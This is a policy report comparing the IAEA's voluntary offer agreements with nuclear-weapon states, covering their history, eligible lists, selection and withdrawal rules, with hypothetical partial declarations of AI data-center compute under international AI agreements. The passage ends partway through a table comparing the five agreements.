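# Eligible facility lists under nuclear voluntary offer agreements as a precedent for partial declarations of AI compute

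## What is a voluntary offer agreement, and what would a partial compute declaration be?

A voluntary offer agreement lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some of the civilian nuclear plants of a state that has nuclear weapons. The state lists the plants it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. Five states have such agreements: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

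A partial compute declaration would apply the same arrangement to artificial intelligence. A state would choose some of the data centers on its territory that train and run AI models, declare them, and accept checks only there. The nuclear agreements are in force and have a record of inspections, while the compute version is hypothetical. Parts of it can draw on published proposals for AI agreements, and the rest is based on analogy with the nuclear agreements.

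### Two classes of state

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, defines a *nuclear-weapon state* as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. The United States did so in 1945, the Soviet Union (whose place Russia now holds) in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so they belong to neither class.

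The non-nuclear-weapon states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons but kept the right to civilian nuclear energy. The same material can be used for both, and a bomb does not take much of it. The US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards* gives 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the amount at which nobody can rule out that a nuclear explosive could be made. The goal of safeguards is to detect a diversion of that much material within one month, or within three months if it is in irradiated reactor fuel.

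*Safeguards* are the IAEA's means of checking. Plant operators keep accounts of their nuclear material, the state reports those accounts to the IAEA, and inspectors compare them with what they find on site. The inspectors also take measurements and samples, and leave cameras and tamper-indicating seals in place. Each non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards under a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which covers "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" (IAEA *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022). In practice that means uranium, plutonium and thorium in civilian use anywhere under the state's control. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements of any type in force in mid-2025, and only three non-nuclear-weapon members of the treaty without a comprehensive one at the end of 2024.

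The five are exempt from this duty because safeguards under the treaty exist to verify a promise not to make nuclear weapons, and the five never made that promise. A nuclear-weapon state would not breach the treaty even if an inspector watched it move plutonium from a reactor to its warhead factory. Inspectors therefore couldn't use a full count of that state's civilian material to check for such a breach, as they do in other states.

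### The state lists, the IAEA selects

The five accept some safeguards anyway. They offered to do so largely to meet the complaint that inspections would put the civil nuclear industries of other countries at a commercial disadvantage. The resulting agreements work in three steps:

1. The state lists. It offers some or all of the material and facilities in its civil nuclear industry, and these make up the *eligible list*.
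2. The IAEA selects. It chooses, from that list, the facilities or parts of facilities where it wants to apply safeguards.
3. Safeguards apply at the selected facilities, and only there.

A facility can thus escape inspection because the state never listed it or because the IAEA did not select it. The state may still report on a listed facility that the IAEA has not selected. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, sends the IAEA accounting reports and basic design information for every facility on offer, according to its *Voluntary Offer Agreement* page. Britain may also remove facilities from the list, or withdraw material, for reasons of national security.

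The two kinds of agreement differ most clearly in what the IAEA tries to detect. In a state with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. In a nuclear-weapon state, its only objective is to detect unpermitted withdrawals of material from safeguards at the selected facilities, so it does not search the rest of the country for hidden plants.

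### Correct and complete

Suppose a state tells its neighbors that it has 100 crates in one warehouse, 250 in a second and 40 in a third. Inspectors count the crates and find exactly those numbers. The declaration is *correct* because everything in it is true. But the state also owns a fourth warehouse, which it did not mention. If the neighbors asked about all its warehouses, the declaration is not *complete*, because it leaves out something it should contain.

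If a state declares only three of its four warehouses, someone can find the fourth only by looking elsewhere or by noticing that the state bought more crates than the three declared warehouses hold. Recounting the crates in those three, weighing them more accurately, or visiting more often would not reveal it.

If the rule instead let the state declare whichever warehouses it likes, it could leave out the fourth warehouse, which is still full, without breaking the rule. The inspectors' report on the other three would be the same, word for word, but a neighbor could infer less from it.

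Checking declarations for completeness took new legal authority and new methods, which came years after checks on correctness had become routine. Inspectors had confined themselves to the facilities and materials that each state declared. Iraq, a non-nuclear-weapon state with a duty to declare everything, exploited this to run a secret weapons program, according to the Arms Control Association. After the IAEA uncovered the program in 1991, its governing board reaffirmed that comprehensive agreements should verify completeness as well as correctness. In 1997 the board approved a model for the *Additional Protocol*, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, mainly so that they can look for undeclared activity. In 1999 the IAEA concluded for the first time that all the nuclear material of a state with both agreements in force remained in peaceful activities.

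The IAEA calls material or activities "undeclared" only if the state was obliged to declare them, a distinction that will matter for data centers. A reactor that a nuclear-weapon state keeps off its eligible list is outside the agreement, so it is not undeclared in this sense.

### AI compute

Developers train a modern AI model by feeding very large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve. The arithmetic runs on specialized chips that perform many operations at once. *AI compute* means these chips and the data centers that house them, but not ordinary servers, even those in the next room. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centers uses the same boundary.

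Chips matter to an agreement when they are used in large numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "large-scale" only for work that occupies thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. It adds that development of the most advanced models was already nearing hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025, which a government could not house in a small site.

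The rules in an AI agreement would mostly concern models rather than chips. For example, developers might have to test a powerful model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before deploying it widely. But models are files, and they take up almost no space. Baker and colleagues concluded by elimination that a verifier should try to account for compute. Electricity has too many other uses, so tracking it would mean prying into the rest of the economy, and algorithms and data have too small a physical footprint. The international agreements proposed so far likewise rely largely on control of hardware, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

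Compute is easier to declare because the hardware can be counted. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. The supply chain also has bottlenecks controlled by few firms. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce them.

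Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Much of that compute is on a modest number of very large campuses. The biggest that Epoch AI knows of, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has computing capacity equal to about 1.475 million H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison), and its computing equipment draws 1,246 megawatts.

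The published proposals generally call for declaring all of this, at least above some size. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bring every cluster of AI chips above a small size, and the vast majority of AI chips overall, into monitored facilities. Baker and colleagues would have organizations declare the large clusters they own and how they use them, and a verifier would check that the declarations are correct and complete. These schemes resemble the comprehensive safeguards agreement, and Baker and colleagues developed their framework by modifying one that the IAEA uses.

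### Declaring only part of it

A *partial compute declaration* instead resembles the voluntary offer, in that the state chooses which of its AI data centers to declare. The idea comes from the nuclear analogy, not from the proposals just described, which require a verifier to rule out omissions.

The sensible unit to declare is the whole site. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other, usually within 10 kilometers, that share a hardware owner or an operator and run AI chips. In nuclear practice, by contrast, the IAEA may select part of a facility. For compute, if a state could declare one data hall and keep the hall beside it private, a job could run across both, and inspectors would see only part of it.

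*Coverage* is the share of a state's AI compute that sits in declared data centers:

coverage = compute at declared sites ÷ all AI compute in the state

All compute left off the list is *undeclared capacity*. The term is broader than the IAEA's "undeclared" because it includes compute that the state was allowed to leave out. It is defined this broadly because a chip can contribute to a training run whether or not omitting it breaks a rule.

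Coverage has to be measured as a share of compute, because a share of sites can be very misleading. Suppose a state has ten data centers, one with the equivalent of 900,000 H100s and the other nine with 100,000 between them. If it declares the nine small ones, it can truthfully say it has opened 90% of its data centers to inspection, even though they hold only 10% of its compute. Real sites are nearly as uneven. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database range from under 50 megawatts to over 1,000, and Epoch estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

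Inspectors can directly measure only the numerator of this formula. They can count the compute at declared sites, but the denominator includes sites they may not visit, so they have to estimate it from outside or rely on the state's figure. Suppose they confirm 1 million H100-equivalents at the declared sites, while outside estimates of the national total range from 1.25 million to 4 million. Coverage could then be as high as 80% or as low as 25%, and undeclared capacity could be anywhere from 250,000 to 3 million H100-equivalents. Better inspections at the declared sites would not narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty is about what the declaration leaves out.

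Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, across 86 sites. Declaring all 86 would therefore still leave out more than half of the world's AI compute. The share of compute declared also doesn't show what the chips are used for. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs, the companies that train the most advanced models. A declaration covering a substantial share of compute could therefore include most of the sites those companies use, or very few of them.

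Baker and colleagues reason that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, since a state with something to hide will hide it where detection is least likely. By that standard, a partial declaration looks hopeless, because the state can move sensitive work to an omitted site without cheating. But they also note that narrower claims need fewer checks. A state that wants to prove that it did something, such as train a particular model in a particular way at a declared site, may not have to account for every other chip it owns.

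The question is whether a true statement about some sites gives other states useful assurance when the declaring state chose the sites. If the sites were chosen at random, a clean result at a few of them would be evidence about the rest. Results from sites the state chose itself don't support that inference, so any assurance they provide must have another basis.

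## Why did nuclear-weapon states offer facilities for inspection?

Nuclear-weapon states offered facilities for inspection to answer a commercial complaint from industrial countries without nuclear weapons. These countries objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty would open their reactors and fuel factories to foreign inspectors, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would operate without inspections. They wanted assurance that signing would not cost them business. A nuclear-weapon state could give some of that assurance by letting inspectors into its civil plants, even though the inspectors would learn little about its weapons.

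### The complaint

At first the US government saw no point in international inspections of its own civil plants. A declassified internal history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA, 2025) records that the question came up in 1966, when Canada proposed that every member of the treaty accept safeguards, with or without nuclear weapons. Britain did not want international inspectors in its civil plants. On July 28 Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, told the disarmament committee in Geneva that safeguards on the civil plants of nuclear-weapon states would not be useful without a *cutoff*, an agreement to stop making nuclear material for weapons. A state with plants producing plutonium for bombs has no need to take any from its power stations, so inspecting the power stations would not slow its weapons production.

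That security argument did not address the concerns of German or Japanese manufacturers. In 1967 Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community opposed the plan to require safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states. According to the US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, in its history of the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, they feared that inspections might interfere with the efficient running of plants and that inspectors with access to buildings and records might take trade secrets.

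France's five partners in the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which ran its own inspections, also worried about French competition. They feared that the treaty would bring IAEA inspectors into their plants but not into those of France, a nuclear-weapon state. Roberto Gaja, a senior Italian diplomat, told US officials in September 1967 that France might escape Euratom's controls as well and attract nuclear investment as a result. The Americans doubted this, according to a longer history of the negotiations released by the U.S. Department of State (2018). Gaja also said that Italy's constitution prohibited treaties that imposed obligations without an adequate return.

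The obvious remedy was for the treaty to impose the same duty on every state. By February 1967, West German officials had adopted this as their fallback position, according to a history by the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev that the International Panel on Fissile Materials (2017) made available in English. They preferred to have no article on safeguards, but if there had to be one, they wanted it to cover civil nuclear industry in nuclear and non-nuclear states alike.

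The Soviet Union refused to have inspectors on its territory. Timerbaev attributes this to a principle that Moscow and Washington had both endorsed in 1961, that the amount of inspection should match the amount of disarmament. The treaty did not require the Soviet Union to give up any weapons, so under this principle it did not have to accept inspections. The treaty would therefore have lost one of its two main sponsors if it had required all members to accept them. Early in 1967 the United States tried to get around the problem by asking Britain to join it in voluntarily placing civil plants under IAEA safeguards.

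### Two offers in three days

US allies knew of the offer months before the public did. At a NATO meeting on September 13, 1967, the West German ambassador said the Anglo-American offer softened the discrimination in the American draft. Canada was ready to reconsider its objection to unequal duties if the United States and Britain made their commitment public.

In a speech on December 2 marking 25 years since the first sustained fission reaction, President Lyndon Johnson promised that once safeguards were in force under the treaty, the United States would let the IAEA apply them to all its nuclear activities, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain announced a similar offer on December 4, with exclusions only for national security. Because these were national promises, the treaty could leave the Soviet Union exempt.

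*IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States*, a 1988 review by the IAEA adviser von Baeckmann, quotes Johnson's reasoning. Johnson did not believe that safeguards would interfere with any country's peaceful activities, and he was not asking others to accept "safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves".

There are two arguments for offering facilities. The first is that burdens should be equal. If a German fuel manufacturer loses time and secrets to inspections, its American competitor should too. The second is that inspections of American plants would serve as a demonstration. A government that thought inspections were ruinous would be unlikely to invite them, so the invitation is some evidence that they are tolerable. Equalizing burdens would require inspectors to visit every competing plant, or at least be likely to, while a demonstration might need only a handful of plants. This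 difference soon mattered because the IAEA could not afford to inspect every facility offered.

### Who would pay?

The treaty took effect in March 1970, and the IAEA's governing board set up a committee to advise on the agreements that would put safeguards into practice. The committee began work that June with nearly 50 states taking part, and the board later asked it to study the cost as well, according to a 1971 IAEA account.

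The American and British offers made the cost problem much worse. The two countries would have as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear-weapon states had in total. Inspecting them all would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget, and about half of it would have been spent on two countries that already had nuclear weapons and were free to build more.

Australia led a group of states that proposed a cheaper plan. The IAEA would carry out full inspections in the two countries only at plants that were advanced in design or sensitive in terms of international competition, and less than full inspections at the other facilities on offer. Italy, Japan and West Germany, which had been among the loudest complainants, endorsed the plan.

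Australia's criteria make sense only as a response to the commercial complaint. Trade secrets are most valuable in plants with new designs, and inspections do the most competitive harm where firms from several countries are bidding for the same orders. An aging reactor that sells electricity to the nearest city has no foreign rival, so foreign firms lose little if inspectors never visit it. Criteria based on weapons risk would have given priority to the plants with the most weapons-usable material.

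Von Baeckmann recalls a suggestion at the time that the IAEA should spend only a fifth to a third of the effort that full safeguards at all civil plants in nuclear-weapon states would take. If full coverage of the US and British plants would have doubled the budget, this reduced effort would have raised it by about 20% to 33%. The IAEA never reached even the reduced level, and by 1988 there were proposals to cut the effort further.

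Australia and several other states also wanted every eligible plant to bear some burden. Plants not under full inspection would still have to submit design information, let inspectors check it on site, keep accounts and send in reports. This time the IAEA objected, fearing that so much information would overwhelm its staff. The negotiators agreed to let the IAEA decide which of the remaining plants, if any, had to meet these requirements, and put the arrangement into a protocol attached to the US agreement. The result was weaker than equal burdens, because any listed plant might have to meet the requirements but most would not at any given time.

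### The purposes each state gave

At least ten years passed between the 1967 promises and the first inspections under them. Britain and the United States included the commercial argument in their agreements, while the other three states gave different reasons.

| State | Agreement in force | Purpose stated in the preamble |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | August 1978 | To encourage states to join the treaty by showing that safeguards bring no commercial disadvantage |
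| United States | December 1980 | The same |
| France | September 1981 | To encourage more states to accept safeguards |
| Soviet Union | June 1985 | To encourage states to join the treaty and accept safeguards, and to develop safeguards further |
| China | September 1989 | To promote peaceful nuclear energy worldwide and support the aims of the IAEA's Statute |

According to the preamble to the US agreement, the offer was meant to show other countries that accepting safeguards would not put them "at a commercial disadvantage". The United States therefore offered every facility without direct national security significance, since a civil plant left out for any other reason would have kept a commercial advantage. The IAEA must also use the same procedures in US plants as in similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states, because lighter inspections in the United States would have left other countries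 at a disadvantage. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation calls this equal treatment essential to the offer's purpose.

Neither term appears in China's agreement, which the IAEA published in French as *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). China offers "certain" civil facilities, which it designates itself. The IAEA follows the procedures in the agreement, with no promise that they will match those used elsewhere. In the preamble, China recalls its policies of not favoring proliferation, requiring safeguards on its nuclear exports, and using nuclear imports only for peaceful purposes. The preamble does not mention commercial disadvantage or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which China had not joined. The agreement could also help with China's nuclear imports. If China had promised safeguards on particular material under another agreement,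 it could ask the IAEA to apply them under this one.

France was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it made its agreement, and it offered only the nuclear material it chose to designate. The Soviet Union listed several power stations and research reactors, and particularly emphasized improving safeguards techniques. Soon after the treaty opened for signature in 1968, diplomats in Vienna had discussed training inspectors and testing methods as reasons for such offers, and a few suitable plants are enough for those purposes.

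The two states that had promised to share a burden made the broad offers. States that wanted to encourage others or show goodwill offered less, which was consistent with their stated purpose.

The Soviet move was still a sharp reversal. Moscow had refused inspections at home in 1967, but it concluded its agreement in February 1985 and received its first inspectors that August. On September 24 the Chinese delegate Zhou Ping told the IAEA's annual conference that China would open some of its civil installations "at an appropriate time", without naming any. The announcement surprised the other delegates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. Western diplomats took it as an attempt to raise international confidence in China, which had ambitious plans for nuclear power. The bargaining over the treaty text had ended 17 years earlier,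 so neither state was offering inspections to get the treaty agreed, as Johnson had.

### Did the offers work?

The offers helped persuade other countries to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards, although some of the strongest claims for them come from interested parties. The State Department bureau judges the US and British offers "instrumental" in getting key industrialized countries to accept the treaty. Von Baeckmann, writing as an IAEA adviser, had no doubt that the offers gave certain countries an additional reason to accept safeguards, and he cites the declaration West Germany made when it signed.

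The diplomatic record of 1967 is better evidence of why the states made these offers. Canada had stated its condition before the offers became public, and the offers met it. Willy Brandt, then West Germany's foreign minister, called Johnson's announcement "a significant step in the direction of equality and mutuality of controls". The Italian president welcomed it immediately.

The dispute continued after the announcement. On December 6, four days after the speech, West Germany was asking its NATO allies for assurances that safeguards would be reciprocal and non-discriminatory. Italy had reservations about all three drafts of the safeguards article then under discussion. Much of the remaining disagreement was over how far the IAEA would rely on Euratom's own inspections, which no American offer could settle. The Japanese welcomed the offer but "were not entirely satisfied", according to the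 history that the U.S. Department of State released, and wanted an overall review of IAEA safeguards after the treaty took effect. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* recounts that West Germany stayed undecided for months after the negotiations ended, despite special US assurances.

The five non-nuclear founding members of Euratom ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 1975, according to *BREXATOM* (Sudakovova, 2019). The first voluntary offer agreement, Britain's, took effect in August 1978, so those five countries committed themselves before the IAEA had inspected anything under the offers. If the offers helped persuade them, it was the promise of inspection that did so, together with the separate agreement that Euratom had negotiated with the IAEA in the meantime.

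The treaty remained unequal even after the promise was kept, because the five nuclear-weapon states could choose whether to accept safeguards and the other members could not. In 1971 the IAEA published a forecast that the remaining fears of non-nuclear-weapon states could disappear entirely once civil material in the nuclear-weapon states was also "adequately safeguarded". In 1988, von Baeckmann reported that safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states gave assurance about only a small fraction of the material.

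At their 1985 review conference, the treaty's members welcomed the four agreements then concluded as strengthening the whole system. But they also recommended pursuing safeguards on all peaceful nuclear activities in all states, and asked for further study of whether the IAEA could afford to cover more civil plants in the nuclear-weapon states. These requests suggest that members did not yet consider the burdens equal.

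### No limits on weapons

This bargaining did not affect the arsenals of the nuclear-weapon states. Romania, a neighbor and nominal ally of the Soviet Union, had more reason than most countries to care what Moscow did with its plutonium. In March 1968 a Romanian minister came to Washington asking for effective controls on all signatories, including the nuclear ones. US officials replied that the Soviet Union would reject such a treaty. They added that even if it accepted safeguards on its civil plants, Romania would be no more secure, because what mattered for Romania was that safeguards applied to non-nuclear states.

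The US agreement is consistent with that answer. It does not limit how the United States uses its nuclear material, which the country may move from an eligible plant to an unlisted one. The United States did later use the agreement for a purpose closer to disarmament, when it offered surplus weapons material for inspection in 1993.

Von Baeckmann conceded in 1988 that safeguards in nuclear-weapon states did not directly contribute to non-proliferation. He thought this could change if those states agreed to reduce and control their weapons. The IAEA could then apply safeguards to all their civil nuclear material and verify that none of it went to military use. Fisher had made a similar argument in Geneva in 1966, saying that inspecting a nuclear-weapon state's civil plants becomes useful for arms control once the state has accepted a limit on the military side.

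## How does a facility enter the list, get selected and leave it?

A US civil nuclear facility joins the eligible list once the government decides that the facility has no direct national security role. The IAEA then chooses whether to select it. The government can take the facility off the list at any time, normally after giving notice. It can also leave the facility on the list and move the nuclear material to a place that inspectors may not visit. The other four states follow the same sequence, though France, Russia and China have far more freedom to choose what to list.

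To see how the terms work, suppose a company wants to build a factory in the United States that makes fuel for nuclear power stations. Each year the factory will turn 500 tonnes of uranium into fuel rods. Uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, will make up 4% of that uranium, far too little for a weapon.

### Getting on the list

The company first applies for a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial nuclear plants in the United States. The NRC then nominates the future factory for the eligible list. According to the NRC's guide *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, last updated in December 2020, federal agencies next assess whether the factory is "associated with activities of direct national security significance to the United States". The agreement uses almost the same words but does not define them, so the agencies decide what they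 mean. A factory that supplies only commercial power stations should pass, but one that also made fuel for the navy's submarines probably would not.

If the factory passes, the State Department sends the updated list to Congress for review. If Congress does not object, the department submits the list to the IAEA.

Under Article 1(b) of the agreement, the United States provides the list and may add or remove facilities "as it deems appropriate". To add the factory, it only has to tell the IAEA which facility it is adding and from what date. The reviews by US agencies and Congress are additional domestic steps, and the IAEA has no part in them.

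A list entry contains very little. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) is 43 pages long and covers the plants that the NRC licenses. Its entry for a power reactor gives the name, the owner's address, the license number, the reactor type, the power output and the operating status. Entries for working reactors do not give the amount of nuclear material on site. The list also includes closed reactors, and the entry for Three Mile Island Unit 2, which shut down in the accident of March 1979, does record that 1,000 kilograms of core debris remain on site.

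The full US list had more than 200 facilities when the agreement took effect in 1980 and close to 300 by December 2020, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*. Being on the list only makes a facility eligible for selection. Until the IAEA selects it, its operator does not have to send accounts to the IAEA or admit IAEA inspectors under this agreement.

### Selection

Under Article 2(b), the IAEA identifies "from time to time" the facilities on the current list where it wants to apply safeguards. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, the United States alone decides which facilities are eligible, and the IAEA alone chooses which of those to safeguard.

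In practice, the US government is also involved in selection and may even prompt it. The IAEA and the government discuss a selection beforehand, and the government usually sends preliminary information about the facility so that the IAEA can check whether selecting it would serve the intended purpose. The NRC lists three kinds of facility that the IAEA typically selects: those involved in international commerce, those where it can improve methods that it will use in other countries, and those where the US government has asked for safeguards to promote a non-proliferation goal. In 1976 the IAEA's director general told its governing board that selection would follow Australia's criteria of advanced design and sensitivity to international competition. Only the first of the NRC's categories is close to these criteria.

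Under Article 2(c), the IAEA must also select and inspect facilities in a way that it and the US government agree takes account of the US duty to treat similar firms alike. If the IAEA inspected the factory for ten years and never visited an American rival that makes the same fuel, the inspected company would bear costs that its competitor escaped. The offer was meant to settle the same complaint between countries. Because both sides must agree, the US government has some influence over selection that Article 2(b) alone would not give it.

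The IAEA dealt with the problem by rotating the facilities it selected. Until 1988 it selected a different commercial fuel factory and two power reactors about every two years, and dropped the previous ones. By the end of 1984, every US commercial plant making fuel for power reactors had been under either full safeguards or the lighter reporting arrangement described below.

The IAEA could not afford to inspect every facility on offer and has selected only a small number in the US. Inspectors will therefore probably never visit a given company on the list.

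### The first months after selection

Suppose the IAEA selects the factory on March 10. The US government must submit design information within 45 days, by April 24. It must send a first inventory report within 30 days of the end of March, by April 30. The two sides then try to settle a detailed agreement for the factory within 90 days of selection, by June 8.

The design information comes from a questionnaire that the company completes with the NRC's help. It describes the building, the route uranium takes through it, and how the company measures and records its stock, but excludes classified information. Federal agencies decide case by case how to give the IAEA commercially sensitive details that it needs. The government can keep drawings it considers especially sensitive on US premises and have IAEA staff read them there. Inspectors may visit to check that the factory matches its description.

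The IAEA uses this information to divide the factory into *material balance areas*, zones where the operator can measure everything that enters and leaves and count what is inside. Suppose the factory starts the year with 60 tonnes of uranium, receives 510 and ships 500. Its books should show 70 tonnes. If a physical count finds 69.95, then 50 kilograms are *unaccounted for*. Measurement error might explain all of that, so the IAEA must give the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

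The first inventory report gives the opening stock for these accounts, which is all the nuclear material in the factory on March 31, the last day of the month of selection. After that, the government reports any changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, and the full balance within 30 days of each physical count. The factory must also supply information about its site under the US Additional Protocol.

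Article 40(c) lets the IAEA apply its procedures before the detailed agreement takes effect, and the agency can make *ad hoc inspections* to verify the first inventory report. At this stage, inspectors may go to any location where the report indicates that there is safeguarded material. Their access narrows once the two sides have agreed on *strategic points*, the places where measurements and cameras can provide the information needed for safeguards. Routine inspectors may then visit only those points and examine the records.

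The detailed agreement for one plant is called a *facility attachment*. Its contents largely follow from Article 3(c), the rule that US plants get the same procedures as similar plants in non-nuclear-weapon states. If inspectors measure fuel rods in a certain way at a Japanese factory, they should measure them the same way at a similar American one. The company may have to reorganize its accounts, since the IAEA's material balance areas can differ from those the NRC requires. The government, the company and the IAEA also work out practical matters, such as where to install equipment and where inspectors will have an office and cabinets.

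Facility attachments can take longer than the 90-day target. The IAEA selected its first US facilities, two reactors and a fuel factory, in early 1981, and their attachments took effect about a year later. The IAEA carried out ad hoc inspections in the meantime.

The agreement also caps the number of routine inspections with a formula that depends on how much material a plant handles and how enriched it is. For low-enriched uranium, the agreement first converts the weight into "effective kilograms" by multiplying it by the square of the enrichment:

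500,000 kg × 0.04² = 800 effective kilograms

The yearly limit for a plant of this type is 100 inspector-days plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram:

100 + (0.4 × 800) = 420 inspector-days

The limit for a power reactor is 50. The factory's limit is higher because inspectors have to weigh and sample its uranium powder and pellets, whereas they can count a reactor's sealed fuel assemblies. Within these limits, the IAEA must keep inspections to the minimum that effective safeguards require.

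The IAEA gives a week's notice of a routine visit to this factory and names the inspectors, though it may make some inspections unannounced. The United States can object to any individual inspector. NRC staff attend, the company provides escorts, and the government can shield equipment or processes it considers sensitive. If it does, the company must make a reasonable effort to let the inspectors collect the necessary data another way.

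### Reporting without inspections

Under the protocol attached to the US agreement, the IAEA can select a listed facility for reporting only, which costs it less than full safeguards.

A reporting-only factory submits the same kinds of information as a fully selected one, covering its design, first inventory, stock changes and material balances. It must also keep its records for at least five years. It does not receive routine inspections, but inspectors may make *design-verification visits*, with at least a week's notice, to check that the plant matches its description. They may visit for any other purpose only if the United States agrees.

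Suppose the factory reports 70 tonnes of uranium but holds only 65. On a design-verification visit, an inspector could confirm that the storage room is where the drawings show it, but would have no right to measure the uranium inside. The false figure could go undetected, because the IAEA would have a report without having verified that it is correct.

In December 2020 four NRC-licensed plants were in this tier. Three make reactor fuel: Framatome in Richland, Washington; Westinghouse in Columbia, South Carolina; and Global Nuclear Fuel in Wilmington, North Carolina. The fourth, Urenco USA in Eunice, New Mexico, enriches uranium. Their reports do little to verify anything in the United States, but the NRC says they help the IAEA track nuclear material going into other countries. If a US factory reports shipping 20 tonnes of fuel to a foreign power station, for example, the IAEA can compare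 that figure with what the station reports receiving.

The reporting-only tier can also prepare a plant for full safeguards. The protocol describes the design information as being for use "in anticipation of" full safeguards, and the existing paperwork carries over if the IAEA later selects the plant for inspections. The IAEA can also move a plant from full safeguards down to reporting only.

### Leaving

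The factory can leave safeguards in three ways.

Under Article 39(c), the IAEA can end its selection of a facility, as it did during the rotation of the 1980s. The facility stays on the eligible list, and the IAEA can select it again.

**The United States withdraws the material.** Article 12 covers nuclear material that leaves a selected facility for an American site that is not on the list. The government must notify the IAEA in advance, and safeguards on the material end when it leaves. The article sets no minimum notice period and does not require the government to give a reason or a destination.

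Material can also leave safeguards by going to a plant that is on the list but not selected. Under Article 3(b), safeguards cover only material in selected facilities, so they stop applying when the material arrives. Article 12 does not require advance notice of such a transfer, and the IAEA would learn of it from the sending facility's next report of stock changes.

**The United States removes the factory from the list.** Article 34 lets it do so at any time. For a selected facility, it must normally give the IAEA advance notice of the date and of the quantity and composition of the nuclear material inside. Safeguards end on the date the United States specifies. The United States may remove a facility without advance notice "in exceptional circumstances", which the agreement does not define. If the IAEA has not selected the facility, the United States only has to name it and give the date.

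It is less clear whether the United States needs a good reason to remove a facility. Article 1(b) allows removals "as it deems appropriate", which suggests complete discretion. But Article 1(a) commits the United States to accept safeguards at all facilities except those with direct national security significance, and removing an ordinary fuel factory to spare its owner some trouble would be hard to reconcile with that commitment. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation takes the narrower view, saying the United States can remove a facility if it becomes associated with activities of direct national security significance. Under either reading, the United States decides whether a facility qualifies for removal.

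A facility can leave the list for innocent reasons. In July 1983 the United States listed a plant in Portsmouth, Ohio, that was to enrich uranium with gas centrifuges. The IAEA selected it the next month and later inspected it. The Department of Energy canceled the project in June 1985. The nuclear material left in July, and the United States took the empty plant off the list two years after adding it.

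One clause, Article 22, limits how much the United States can take out. While this agreement is in force, the clause suspends safeguards that earlier US agreements required on particular nuclear material, but the material under safeguards must at least match, in amount and composition, what those agreements would have covered. In August 1981, for example, the IAEA selected a closed government research reactor where some plutonium was stored, which met an existing obligation to keep two kilograms of plutonium under safeguards. The United States could swap that plutonium for other plutonium, but it could not withdraw it without replacing it. The other four agreements contain similar clauses. These clauses protect only material that is subject to some other commitment, which may be only a small share of a state's stock.

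These exits also determine what counts as a violation. Safeguards at the factory are supposed to detect withdrawals "other than in accordance with the terms" of the agreement, and the main term is advance notice. If inspectors find that five tonnes of uranium are gone, that is a breach only if the government did not notify the IAEA. The IAEA's governing board could then call on the United States to remedy the breach, and could report a failure to do so under the IAEA's Statute.

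### How the five agreements differ

The five agreements differ over what the state must include on its list and how easily it can change the list later. Britain's current terms are in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024). They took effect on December 31, 2020, and replaced an earlier arrangement that involved Euratom, which Britain had left. Euratom remains a party to the French agreement, published as the IAEA's *Texte de l’Accord conclu le 27 juillet 1978 entre la France* (1981). Russia's terms are the ones the Soviet Union accepted, published as the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985).

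| State | Who defines the list | What the state may leave out | Notice for removal or withdrawal | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The United States, starting from all its facilities | Facilities associated with activities of direct national security significance | Advance notice to remove a selected facility, except in exceptional circumstances; advance notice to withdraw material to an unlisted site | Ends if the United States leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty; otherwise six months' notice by either party, if they cannot agree on changes needed to keep the agreement serving its purpose |
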